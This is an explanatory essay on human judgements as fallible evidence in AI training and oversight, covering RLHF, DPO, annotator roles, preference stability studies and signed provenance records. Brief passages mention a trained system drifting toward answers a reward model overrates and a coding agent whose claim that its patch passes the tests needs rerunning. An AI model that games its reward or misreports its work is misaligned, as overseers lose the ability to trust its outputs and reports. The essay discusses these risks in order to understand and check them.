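# Human judgements as fallible, revocable evidence in AI training and oversight

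## How human judgements enter AI training and oversight

Developers train and supervise AI systems partly by using people's verdicts on what the systems do. A person might pick the better of two answers, mark a reply as harmful, or approve a software agent's payment. Each recorded verdict is a judgement, and the judge who gives it may be a paid annotator, an expert, an auditor or an ordinary user. The best-known way of using judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer collects judgements, fits a model that predicts them, and adjusts the AI system until its outputs score well under that model. Christiano and colleagues popularised the present form of RLHF in 2017. It was the main way of preparing language models for release by 2023, when *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues)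 surveyed its flaws.

### From one choice to a changed system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's verdicts on answers from many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model, answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The judge preferred GPT-4's answer.

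Training needs only the question, the preferred answer and the other answer from this episode, and the record has no field for the judge's reason. The judge may have known that Zuma had left office, liked the caution, or simply favoured longer answers. The record would look the same in each case, so we can't tell from it what the choice is evidence of.

From a large number of such records the developer builds a reward model, which gives any answer to any question a single number. The usual construction starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text, removes the final layer, and puts in its place one that outputs a score. No judge ever supplied a score, so the developer has to infer the scores from the choices. The standard bridge is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

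P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r_a − r_b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_a and r_b are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score does not change them, and a reward of 4.2 means nothing by itself. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, this means minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all n records.

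The next stage is reinforcement learning. The AI system writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the system towards the kind of answer that scores well. The algorithm aims to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Developers add the penalty because the reward model makes mistakes, and a system under strong pressure to score well will drift towards answers that the reward model overrates. By the end of training, the choice about South Africa has had some small effect on answers to questions that no judge saw. It may have made the system more accurate about heads of state, or only more likely to add caveats.

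Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves out the reward model. Its starting point is a piece of algebra. For the penalised objective just described, one can write down the best possible system exactly, and turning that expression round gives the reward of an answer in terms of the system's own probabilities:

reward of an answer = β × log(probability under the new system / probability under the starting system) + a constant

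β sets the strength of the penalty. The constant is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer can therefore fit the formula to the recorded choices by changing the system directly, which raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. This is simpler and takes less computation than training a separate reward model, but it relies just as fully on the Bradley-Terry assumption. Liu and colleagues think a separate reward model can still be the better choice where data are scarce or the assumption fits badly.

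Both methods give every record the same weight, 1/n, and the formula has no variable for the judge. A specialist's considered choice therefore counts as much as a tired annotator's misclick. Liu and colleagues point out that the model treats all annotators' answers as if the same preference mechanism produced them.

When one judge compares a pair once, the loss on that record keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so the record alone would push the predicted probability of the judge's choice towards 100%. Only the other records and the limits on training prevent this. If ten judges compare the same pair and eight choose a, the best-fitting gap is ln 4, about 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 80%. Standard training therefore derives uncertainty from disagreement among records, and a dataset with one judge for each pair contains little disagreement.

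### The kinds of judgement

Comparisons dominate training because choosing is easier than writing. Lambert remarks in *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training (the stages of training after a model learns to predict text) that people can say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, while Arena, a public site where users compare models, let them declare one. Most developers then reduce each judgement to a chosen and a rejected answer before training, so slight and strong preferences leave identical records.

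A rating scores one output by itself, for instance from 1 to 5. According to Lambert, developers mostly keep ratings as supplementary data. A label puts an output into a category, such as harmful or harmless. A thumbs-up in a chat product is the simplest kind of label. Written critiques carry far more information than ratings or labels, but they are harder to collect, and few developers train on them at scale.

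Anthropic engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), according to the July 2026 system card, or safety and capability report, for its model Claude Opus 5.

Two other kinds of judgement, approvals and audit findings, belong more to oversight than to training. A user gives or refuses approval before an AI acts, for example when a coding agent asks to delete files or an assistant asks to send an email. Unlike a rating, an approval is both a judgement that the action is acceptable and permission to take it. An audit finding is a tester's conclusion about a whole system. Anthropic lists attack exercises by outside experts and third-party assessments among the evidence for its decisions on catastrophic risk, along with automated tests and trials that measure how much a model helps people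 with a dangerous task. For the chemical and biological risks of Opus 5, however, it ran only automated tests because it considered the model no more capable there than its Mythos 5, and it reserved expert judgement, which is expensive, for more capable models.

### AI graders and checkable rewards

Developers have little reason to ask a person to check an answer when a program can do it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the two main alternatives to human feedback. With verifiable rewards, a program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. With rubric rewards, someone writes explicit criteria for quality, an AI grader (a model that scores outputs) marks each criterion, and the marks add up to a reward. Rubrics extend automated rewards to open-ended work, but these rewards depend heavily on the grader.

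By 2026 these methods had replaced many uses of human preference judgements. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded tasks a standard stage of post-training. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single stage of verifiable rewards that covers coding, mathematics and search, as well as chat and safety, which once relied mainly on human preferences. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model with a rubric-guided grader, and that the network being trained does the grading itself. The company says this works better and needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), even the grader's training scores come from models. Several leading models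 score each response, and the grader is trained to match their median score on each criterion.

Human labels are still used. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) includes a stage of RLHF in which an AI grader compares every pair of outputs for a prompt. The data for that stage include Nvidia's HelpSteer3 preference dataset, a selection of votes from Arena, and synthetic safety data. The grader in such a set-up has itself been trained on human judgements. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes rewarding the grader during training for matching the preference rankings and helpfulness scores in the dataset. It calls these rankings and scores "ground-truth", so the grader is also rewarded for reproducing any mistakes the human judges made.

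The leading closed developers disclose less. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning as a type of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions, synthetic data and material made with experienced professionals, but has no entry for preference data. Both are short regulatory forms, so an omission is weak evidence that the data were absent. Neither gives the share of the training signal that comes from people.

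Much human judgement seems to have moved to earlier stages of AI development. *Humans in the machine*, a bianet press report, describes how platforms such as Mercor and Surge now recruit programmers, lawyers and investment bankers to write difficult prompts, assess a model's reasoning and grade its work. The Nemotron 3.5 Super experiments used five sets of tasks that Surge's experts had built. Training on the software-engineering set raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a test of programming ability, from 86.9% to 92.1%. Someone still had to decide what counted as a solution to each task. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes that even in mathematics, being able to check an answer does not settle what to reward, since a developer may also care about style or length.

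There may be fewer human verdicts for each unit of training, but each verdict can affect more of it. When a person misjudges one answer in a large preference dataset, the damage is usually small, but a mistaken criterion in a rubric affects every output that the grader marks against it.

### One judgement in Bayes' terms

The equal weights of standard training are a convention. Bayes' theorem gives a way to say how much a judgement ought to count. Take the claim that GPT-4's answer about South Africa is the better of the two, and suppose that before anyone looks, the odds are even, 1 to 1. A judge now chooses that answer. Suppose the judge's reliability on questions of this kind is 80%, whichever answer is in fact better. If the claim is true, the judge chooses GPT-4's answer with probability 0.8; if it is false, with probability 0.2. The ratio of the two is the likelihood ratio:

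0.8 / 0.2 = 4

Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds, 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%.

The result equals the judge's reliability only because the starting odds were even. If other evidence had already made the claim 90% likely, the same verdict would raise it to about 97%. If other evidence had made it 10% likely, the verdict would raise it only to about 31%. A judge who is right half the time has a likelihood ratio of 1, so that judge's verdicts should not change anyone's estimate.

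The 73% in the Bradley-Terry example is the probability that a judge will choose an answer, given the scores, whereas this 80% is the probability that the answer is better, given that a judge chose it. Inferring quality from choices requires knowing the judge's reliability, which the standard training record does not contain.

A person's reliability also depends on their working conditions. One contractor told bianet that a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that pay was withheld for work that ran over. This is a single account, but experts are probably right less often under those conditions than when they have ample time.

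Human judgements are fallible. Casper and colleagues list haste, inattention, a partial view of what the system did, and answers that sound confident but are wrong among the reasons people approve of bad outputs. Judgements also hold only in a context. "Jacob Zuma" was the correct answer to "Who is the president of South Africa?" until February 2018, and Lambert observes that people's preferences depend on framing and can drift even while they are labelling. Judgements are also revocable, since a judge may decide that the choice was a mistake, change their mind or withdraw consent to its use, perhaps long after a developer has trained a reward model and an AI system on it.

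## What a human judgement is evidence of

The calculation about South Africa's president assumed that one of the two answers really was better, which is a safe assumption when the question is who holds an office. Many of the questions that developers ask judges have no such factual answer, and nobody can say whether a judge is 80% reliable without first specifying what the judge is meant to be right about. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, observes that developers seldom specify this. He distinguishes three roles that judges might have, which are extending the designers' own views, supplying independent evidence, and exercising authority.

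### Three roles for a judge

Judges who extend the designers' views answer as the designers would if they had time to look at every case. The designers have no reason to defer to a verdict they disagree with. Coyne's clearest example is InstructGPT, a 2022 project in which OpenAI fine-tuned language models with RLHF. Its researchers said they were aligning the models to their own preferences. They wrote the judges' instructions, settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and treated 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft minimum when hiring. The target of such a verdict is what the designers would have said, and a judge's reliability is how often the judge agrees with them.

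Judges who supply evidence can give the designers a reason to change their minds. If the designers think a reply is harmless and a well-placed judge calls it harmful, it would be irrational for them to ignore that judgement. Coyne distinguishes evidence about a fact, such as whether a stated dose of medicine is correct, from evidence about what a community believes or prefers. To supply evidence about a fact, a judge needs credentials, such as first-hand knowledge or expertise. Evidence about a community's views can come from someone who is good at reading public opinion, or from people who need only belong to a representative sample and report their own reactions.

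Anthropic's early RLHF work, published in 2022, fits the evidence role best. The company let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, picked them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues, and did not filter them by agreement. In DeepMind's work from the same year, judges had to say whether replies broke specific rules, such as one against giving financial advice. Coyne takes these judges to be detecting something objective. That reading is debatable, since judges who apply a developer's rules could equally be extending the developer's views.

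Judges who exercise authority settle a question because of who they are. Their verdict gives the developer a reason to act without first showing that anything is true, much as a vote does. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has this authority. A group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to let their decisions stand. One could object that the developer hires the judges, writes the questions and decides how to count the answers. Coyne replies that governments also set up independent agencies and then accept their decisions. Reliability has no clear meaning in this role, because the verdict has no separate target to match.

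Each role makes different demands on a training pipeline:

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check | How to combine verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to reproduce the designers' verdicts | Which answer best fits company policy? | The designers' own labels; agreement among judges | One verdict per item, with dissent as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement among judges | Usually the majority verdict |
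| Evidence about a population's views | A representative sample, or good readers of opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither of these checks fits | The share of judges giving each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither of these checks fits | Majority rule as a starting point, subject to arguments about fairness |

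Agreement among judges is a common check on data quality, but it makes sense only where all the judges are trying to reach the same correct answer. If a developer wants to know the range of public opinion, removing judges with unusual answers makes the sample less representative.

### Which roles can go together

Authority and extension are incompatible, because a developer who selects judges for agreement, trains them on worked examples and overrides them when they deviate has removed the independence that the judges' authority would depend on. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because judges cannot follow two standards that diverge. Coyne allows one exception. If the designers themselves want outputs that are in fact harmless, they should choose judges who are good at recognising harm, whether or not those judges think like the designers.

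Authority and evidence are easier to combine. The philosopher David Estlund compares political representatives to juries. People have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random. Coyne concedes that it is hard to say in advance what a pipeline that mixes authority and evidence should look like.

Developers also mix roles by accident. InstructGPT's judges had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the instruction didn't specify whose idea of harm to use. One judge may follow what seems to be company policy, another their own conscience, and a third their guess at what the public would say, yet all three produce records in the same format. Coyne conjectures that such vagueness partly explains why judges in this field often agree so little. He is more worried about developers who advertise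 public input while keeping control of the results, because they appear to have handed over some of the responsibility for harm when they have kept most of it.

Coyne would have a developer choose the judges' role by looking at the standard behind the question. If the standard holds whatever anyone believes, judges should normally supply evidence about facts. If the standard consists of a community's beliefs or values, they should supply evidence about those. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the matter, evidence is no longer an option, and the developer has to choose between extension and authority. A company's property rights and reputation favour extension for matters such as tone. Extension also keeps responsibility with the developer, while democratic legitimacy favours authority in high-impact decisions. These considerations can conflict on the same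 question, and Coyne gives no formula for weighing them.

He mainly recommends splitting broad qualities into parts and giving each part its own pipeline. Even helpfulness divides into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The developer still has to decide how much each part counts towards the final reward, and someone needs a role in that decision too.

The same analysis applies when an AI does the scoring. In constitutional AI, a model judges outputs against written principles, and Coyne regards the designers' choice of those principles as extension. A variant called Collective Constitutional AI lets a representative outside group choose the principles, which moves the method towards authority.

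### Four questions put to ten judges

Suppose ten people judge whether a piece of code is correct, and seven say yes. If each is right 80% of the time and they err independently, every yes multiplies the odds that the code is correct by 4, and every no divides them by 4. The likelihood ratio is 4⁷ / 4³ = 256, so even odds become 256 to 1. The three dissenters are almost certainly wrong, and the developer loses little by recording the code as correct and discarding the vote split. This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that a majority of independent judges becomes more reliable as their number grows, provided each is right more often than not. The reasoning fails if the judges share a misconception, and estimating their reliability is a separate problem.

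Suppose that ten people drawn at random from a community hear a joke, and seven find it offensive. The best estimate is that 70% of the community would be offended, with a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 89%. A hundred judges with the same split would narrow the interval to about 60% to 78%, but 30 of them would still not be offended. Those who were not offended have reported their own reactions correctly. If the developer records the joke only as "offensive", the record omits the share of the community that would be offended, which is what the developer wanted to measure.

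The wording of the question affects what a judgement is evidence of. Judges asked "would this community find the joke offensive?" are estimating other people's reactions and can get them wrong, so their disagreement is partly error. If judges are instead asked whether they find the joke offensive themselves, their disagreement is data about the community.

The question "Which answer do I prefer?" is about the judge's own taste, so if seven out of ten people prefer one answer, that is no evidence that the other three misjudged their own taste. Coyne notes that a bare request for a preference need not be a request for evidence about anything, and could be an invitation to exercise authority. However, a developer who trains a personal assistant on the choice wants to know what the user will like next week. The developer is then using the choice as evidence of a lasting preference, and even a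 sincere judge can mislead by skimming an answer or picking one they would not pick again.

For "should the system refuse?", Coyne's example is whether a language model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. There is a fact about who won. He assigns the choice between answering and refusing to authority all the same, because it raises questions of democratic legitimacy. On that view, a seven-to-three vote outvotes three people without showing that they were mistaken. Other refusals depend partly on facts, such as whether a set of instructions would really help someone to make a weapon, and a random sample of the public is poorly placed to judge those. (An order to stop a running system raises further questions about authority, which belong with approvals.)

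Hate speech is a harder case. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection (2021)* places it on a spectrum between objective questions, where judges should agree, and subjective ones such as the best flavour of ice cream, where there is no reason to expect agreement. Usually, the majority label overrules the rest. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, tested a questionnaire on 170 annotators and found that differences between them, including age and personality, were related to the labels they chose. A majority vote therefore discards some information about who finds what hateful. Still, not every minority label is sound. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, in *VariErr NLI*, reserve the word "error" for labels that people assign for invalid reasons, and they propose a two-round annotation procedure to separate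 errors from valid variation. A developer can't make that distinction from a record that contains only a choice, like the one about South Africa.

When people genuinely disagree, somebody has to decide whose view will count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that makes this decision explicit. It starts from a dataset labelled by people from different groups. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, for example by reserving half the seats for members of a group that abusive comments often target. A model predicts how each individual annotator would label a new comment. The system then fills the seats repeatedly with different annotators who fit the specification, averages the predicted labels within each jury, and takes the median of those averages as its ruling.

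Coyne counts jury learning as an example of authority, because the method depends on which people should determine the result. It only partly meets his own conditions. The developer allocates the seats, so the jury need not represent the public. The jurors also never see the comment. Their "votes" are predictions from earlier labels, so they are evidence of what those people would have decided. A poor prediction would attribute a view to a juror who does not hold it.

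### Whether there is a preference to measure

All of this assumes that a judge has a belief or a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers have not earned that assumption. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. RLHF treats each recorded response as a measurement of a preference that the judge already holds.
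2. People often answer without holding any opinion, construct a preference on the spot, or understand the question differently from one another.
3. They do this most on abstract, unfamiliar or value-laden questions, which matter most for alignment.
4. Preference datasets contain the inconsistency that one would expect if judges were doing this.
5. The inconsistency tilts results in one direction, so averaging over many judges does not remove it.
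6. Developers should therefore check whether responses measure preferences before deciding how to combine them.

The opening premise overstates what the mathematics requires. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only a probability of choosing each answer, and a judge who picks answer a in 75% of contexts fits it well. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a weak preference can be defensible, but they object that the same 75% could come from someone weighing real considerations, from someone with no view at all, or from the order in which the answers appeared. Developers should distinguish between these cases even though the formula treats them alike.

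In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave essentially random answers when an interviewer repeated a political question months later. He called such answers non-attitudes. Other experiments showed that people choose differently when a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when it has a "10% mortality rate", which suggests that they assemble a preference from whatever the wording brings to mind. A word like "helpful" can also mean informative to one judge and emotionally supportive to another. Each judge may answer consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal the difference.

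It is less certain how far these findings apply to AI training. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, comparing two concrete answers is often a more direct task than stating an opinion on public policy, and judges probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

One test of the argument on real data used pairs of ratings in which the same judge had scored very similar material twice on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs (20%) differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, 240 of 673 did (36%). For the median PRISM judge, though, the share was 56%, which suggests that a few consistent judges with many pairs dominate the pooled figure of 20%.

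Forty-four of the PRISM cases involved the same prompt, response and model. One judge scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement failures, such as careless reading, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They had selected all 44 because the scores conflicted, so 57% is a share of the inconsistencies, not a measure of how often judges in general lack an attitude. The categories also depend partly on content. Conflicting scores for a greeting count as a non-attitude because there is little in a greeting to have an attitude about, so their finding that generic content produced only non-attitudes is close to true by definition. The scores may also conflict because judges score an answer relative to others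 they have just seen, so a judge could give the same text different scores without any change in preferences.

PluriHarms tested the effect of wording by comparing ratings of requests it treated as equivalent. Of 281 pairs of ratings, 17% differed by more than 30 points. One judge rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safeguards 100 in one phrasing and 0 in another. This result is harder to explain away, although the 281 comparisons come from only three pairs of requests.

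The claim that less consistent judges tend to rate content as less harmful rests on the same dataset. The more consistent half of the judges rated content about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent judges reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. That matters to a developer who uses those verdicts, but it doesn't show that the remaining judges were right. Someone who gives nearly everything 100 will look very consistent, so the scale may create part of the correlation between consistency and harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting judges by consistency would produce a better reward model.

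They answer several other objections. The inconsistencies persisted among judges who passed attention checks, and varied with content and wording, which counts against blaming inattention. Richer statistical models could give each judge and item its own noise level, but a developer could not tell from that number whether to exclude a response with no preference behind it or rewrite a badly worded question. Diagnostic tests cost money, but repeating a small subset of items would be cheap. Finally, they accept that verifiable rewards may make preference data less important, as such rewards already have in much of post-training, but point out that people still shape what counts as safe or acceptable.

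I find the argument persuasive as a case for testing, and much weaker as an estimate of how much preference data is empty.

### Asking the same judge twice

The most direct test is to ask the same person the same question again. On subjective questions, this has an advantage over comparing different judges, because people with different tastes should still each answer consistently. But *Consistency is Key*, a systematic review of work on language data by Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, found that researchers rarely report how well annotators agree with their own earlier labels.

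*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their own judgements. Participants compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, where only one answer drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) where they had first called an answer much better, and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it slightly better.

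These numbers are very weak evidence. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for the overall match rate would run from about 57% to 77%, and the real uncertainty is larger because only ten people made them. The gap between strong and slight preferences is 15 points, with an interval from about −7 to +37, so the test does not establish that strong preferences are steadier. The 32% of cases that did not match need not all be reversals, since a change to "about the same" would also count as a mismatch. The project nonetheless dropped slight preferences and kept 291 strong ones for its reward model, which may well be sensible, but the repeat test does little to support that choice.

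*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two larger studies from medical ethics, in which people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The studies had 30 and 82 participants and repeated some cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the 82-person study, participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on uncontroversial cases and about 86% to 88% on controversial ones. Accidental selections probably explain little of the inconsistency, because participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of trials.

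Participants split 53% to 47% on one of the controversial cases, but individuals gave their usual answer 86% of the time. If everyone had been guessing, that figure would have been about 60%. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people with fairly settled views, which is a good reason not to treat it as noise.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. They departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often on cases with more trade-offs. This measure looks much more favourable than 68% agreement, but the two are not on the same scale. If someone gives their usual answer with probability q each time, two separate answers match with probability

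q² + (1 − q)²

For q = 0.8 this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so a departure rate of 20% corresponds to 68% agreement between two occasions. A departure rate of 6% corresponds to about 89% agreement. The small test's result is in line with the harder kidney cases, although choosing a chatbot's answer is a very different task.

By the same arithmetic, a single choice has a likelihood ratio of 4 as evidence of a settled preference when q = 0.8. Two matching choices have a combined ratio of 16, and two conflicting choices have a combined ratio of 1.

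A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) compares repeated human and AI annotations of sections in 50 research articles. The AI model reproduced its own labels more closely than the people reproduced theirs, but the paper warns that a model can repeat the same bias in every run. Repetition can reveal an unstable target or a careless judge, but not a consistent misconception.

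A changed answer is also ambiguous. Some participants in a study by Keswani and colleagues relied on fewer patient characteristics as the sessions went on. A developer would want to ignore the later answers if these participants had grown tired, but to prefer those answers if the participants had worked out what mattered to them. The choices alone don't show which happened, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers also need to collect people's reasons.

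## Proof and attestation

A judge's reasons make a choice easier to interpret, but a developer has to trust the judge for both. A proof is an argument or computation that anyone can check without trusting its author. An attestation is a statement by an identified party that something is true, and its strength as evidence depends on how reliable and honest that party is. Every human judgement in a training set is an attestation. Attestations can still be strong evidence, since an experienced chemist's word that a compound is toxic may deserve more confidence than a correct calculation from a crude model of the body.

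A claim can rest on attestation at first and on proof later. On a press call in September 2026, OpenAI announced a result about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Next Web reported that the company published no proof that day, so outsiders had only its word. Soon afterwards OpenAI released a written proof that a smooth fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can develop a singularity in finite time. It also released a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a small program called the kernel can check step by step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run this check, so nobody needs to take the company's word for the mathematics.

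### Tests, measurements and logs

Much of the evidence in AI development lies between proof and attestation. Suppose a coding agent reports that its patch passes all 200 tests. A developer who has the patch and the tests can rerun the tests instead of relying on the report. The rerun establishes that the code gives the expected results on these 200 inputs in this environment, but not that it works on other inputs. Somebody also had to decide which results to expect.

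A measurement is harder to check than a proof. If a page's loading time was recorded as 180 milliseconds last Tuesday, the developer can time the page again today, but that produces a new measurement under today's conditions. Confidence in the old figure still depends on the instrument and on whoever recorded it. Similarly, when a judge rates the same answer again, the second rating is a new measurement.

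Logs record events that nobody can repeat, such as an approval at 14:05. With each entry, software can store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry and the previous hash. Changing an old entry changes every later hash, so a reader who kept a copy of the latest one can check by computation whether the earlier entries have been altered. The reader must still trust whoever wrote the entries that they were true when written.

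### What a signature establishes

Software signs a record by computing its hash and combining that with a secret key that only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the record has changed. Condrey (2026), in *Witnessd*, notes that a valid signature proves possession of the key and a commitment to the content. Identifying the signer also requires trusting the record of who owns the key and trusting that the owner kept the secret key private.

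Condrey's example is Alice, who signs a document she generated with a language model. Her signature is valid, and she could also invent a series of drafts and sign each one. His system, Witnessd, tries to add evidence that somebody typed the text. It inserts delays of 0.5 to 3 milliseconds between keystrokes, each computed from a secret, the state of the document and the rhythm of the typing. In tests, all 1,000 genuine records passed and all 30,000 attacks failed. But the security argument assumes that the forger lacks the secret, and Condrey concedes that someone with deep enough access to the computer could extract it. Someone who copies out a chatbot's answer by hand also produces a valid record.

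His more useful idea is to combine checks that depend on different parties. A critic can always object that a document "could have been backdated". If an outside service has also timestamped it, the critic has to make a more specific claim, for example that an administrator set the clock back between 14:00 and 14:47, and an investigator can test that claim.

People can misread even an honest signature. *ClawXiv* (2026), a proposal for archiving research by people and AI systems, argues that when an AI wrote most of a draft, a person's signature should count as approval rather than a claim of authorship. Approval here means that the person reviewed the work and released it. Cryptography supports only the release, because the signature would be the same if the person had not read the draft.

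A signed record can also mislead by omission. C2PA is an industry standard for signed records inside image and other media files. According to *AI Identity* (2026), these records identify the AI model that made or modified the content, and support disclosure duties under the EU's AI Act and a California law. In the experiments of *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), an AI-generated image carried a record that listed a photo editor and left out the field for AI origin. The signature was valid because the standard does not require that field. The experimenters issued their own certificate, so the result does not show how carefully commercial issuers vet their customers.

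The judge in the South Africa example is right 80% of the time, so a "yes" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the records are unsigned and a forger has replaced 10% of them with a "yes", whatever the truth, the probability of a "yes" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.82 when the claim is true and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28 when it is false. The ratio falls to about 2.9. Signatures that stop the forgery restore it to 4 but can't raise it further, because the remaining errors are the judge's own.

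The same limit applies to attestations across the AI supply chain. For a legal-advice app, one lawyer might attest that her textbook is in the model's training data, and another might attest that he reviewed 100 of the model's answers and found them sound. The model's developer could attest that a particular answer came from the model, and the app's maker could attest that the app uses it. If each record contains the identifier of the one it builds on, a buyer can check by computation every link from the app back to the review. The buyer still has to judge whether the 100 answers resemble the questions that the app's users ask.

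### When a statement alone justifies belief

Philosophers have long debated when and why a hearer is justified in believing a speaker. David Hume, quoted in Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), thought that no kind of reasoning was "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from what others tell us.

Reductionists think that a hearer is justified in believing testimony only if they have positive reasons to think the speaker's testimony is reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony, and nothing may outweigh them. Reductionists' best argument is that requiring no positive reasons would permit gullibility, since someone could justifiably believe an anonymous blogger simply because they knew nothing against that person.

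One version of reductionism requires evidence that people generally tell the truth. This can become circular, because a hearer might need Bill to confirm what Alice said, Carly to confirm that Bill is reliable, and then Alice to confirm that Carly is. A local version requires only evidence about this speaker on this kind of subject, which the hearer can get from knowing the speaker for a long time.

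Non-reductionists hold that people may believe what they hear unless they have reason to doubt it. They point to a traveller who asks a stranger in a foreign country the way to a hotel and seems justified in following the directions. Young children also learn from their parents long before they can test whether their parents are reliable. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century philosopher, compared testimony to perception, which people rely on without first proving that their eyes work. Reductionists can reply that even the traveller has some evidence from the context, though it is unclear whether that is enough.

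Unlike the traveller, a developer sees thousands of verdicts from the same judge and can mix in questions whose answers it already knows. It also knows about time limits and pay rules that encourage haste, which non-reductionists would also count as reasons for doubt. Under both theories, the developer should therefore check the judge. The theories differ more over a new judge with no track record, whom a reductionist would not trust without some evidence of reliability.

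The reductionist standard is hard to meet in full. The "known" answers usually come from experts, so they are testimony too. A judge's verdict on code can eventually be checked without relying on testimony, by running the code, but a verdict on whether a joke is offensive can be checked only against more people's reactions.

Judges who give no reasons may also agree less than they seem to. The encyclopedia describes two detectives who both report that there was exactly one thief. One has evidence that only Steph did it, and the other has evidence that only Seth did. Similarly, two reviewers might mark a stated dose of medicine as wrong, one because it seems too high and the other because it seems too low. If their reasons aren't recorded, the two reviewers will appear to confirm each other.

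Some philosophers deny that testimony justifies belief by being evidence. On the assurance view, a speaker who tells you something gives you a kind of guarantee, and the guarantee justifies your belief. The standard objection is that an eavesdropper who knows as much about the speaker as you do receives no guarantee, yet her belief seems no worse supported than yours. A company that buys another company's preference data is in the eavesdropper's position. The judgements are as good evidence for the buyer as for the original client if both know the same things about the judges, but the buyer usually knows less.

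### A grade that a model cannot award itself

Most AI systems state guesses and well-supported facts in the same tone. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, describes a system, EG-VAR, that labels an answer "verified" only if the answer descends from data that a tool actually retrieved. Ren tested it on questions about tables, such as which US state has the highest rate of HIV infection. It works as follows:

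1. A language model restates the question as a formal goal in Lean.
2. The model queries the table through a tool. Ordinary deterministic software runs the query and returns a payload that records the query, the source and the result. The model can use these payloads but cannot create them.
3. A rule called a lift connects the stored data to a claim about the world. The tool can attest only that a certain cell contains "alabama", and the lift specifies what this cell means.
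4. The model proposes a proof, and the Lean kernel checks it. The only rule that creates the grade "verified" requires a payload. If no proof succeeds, the system abstains.

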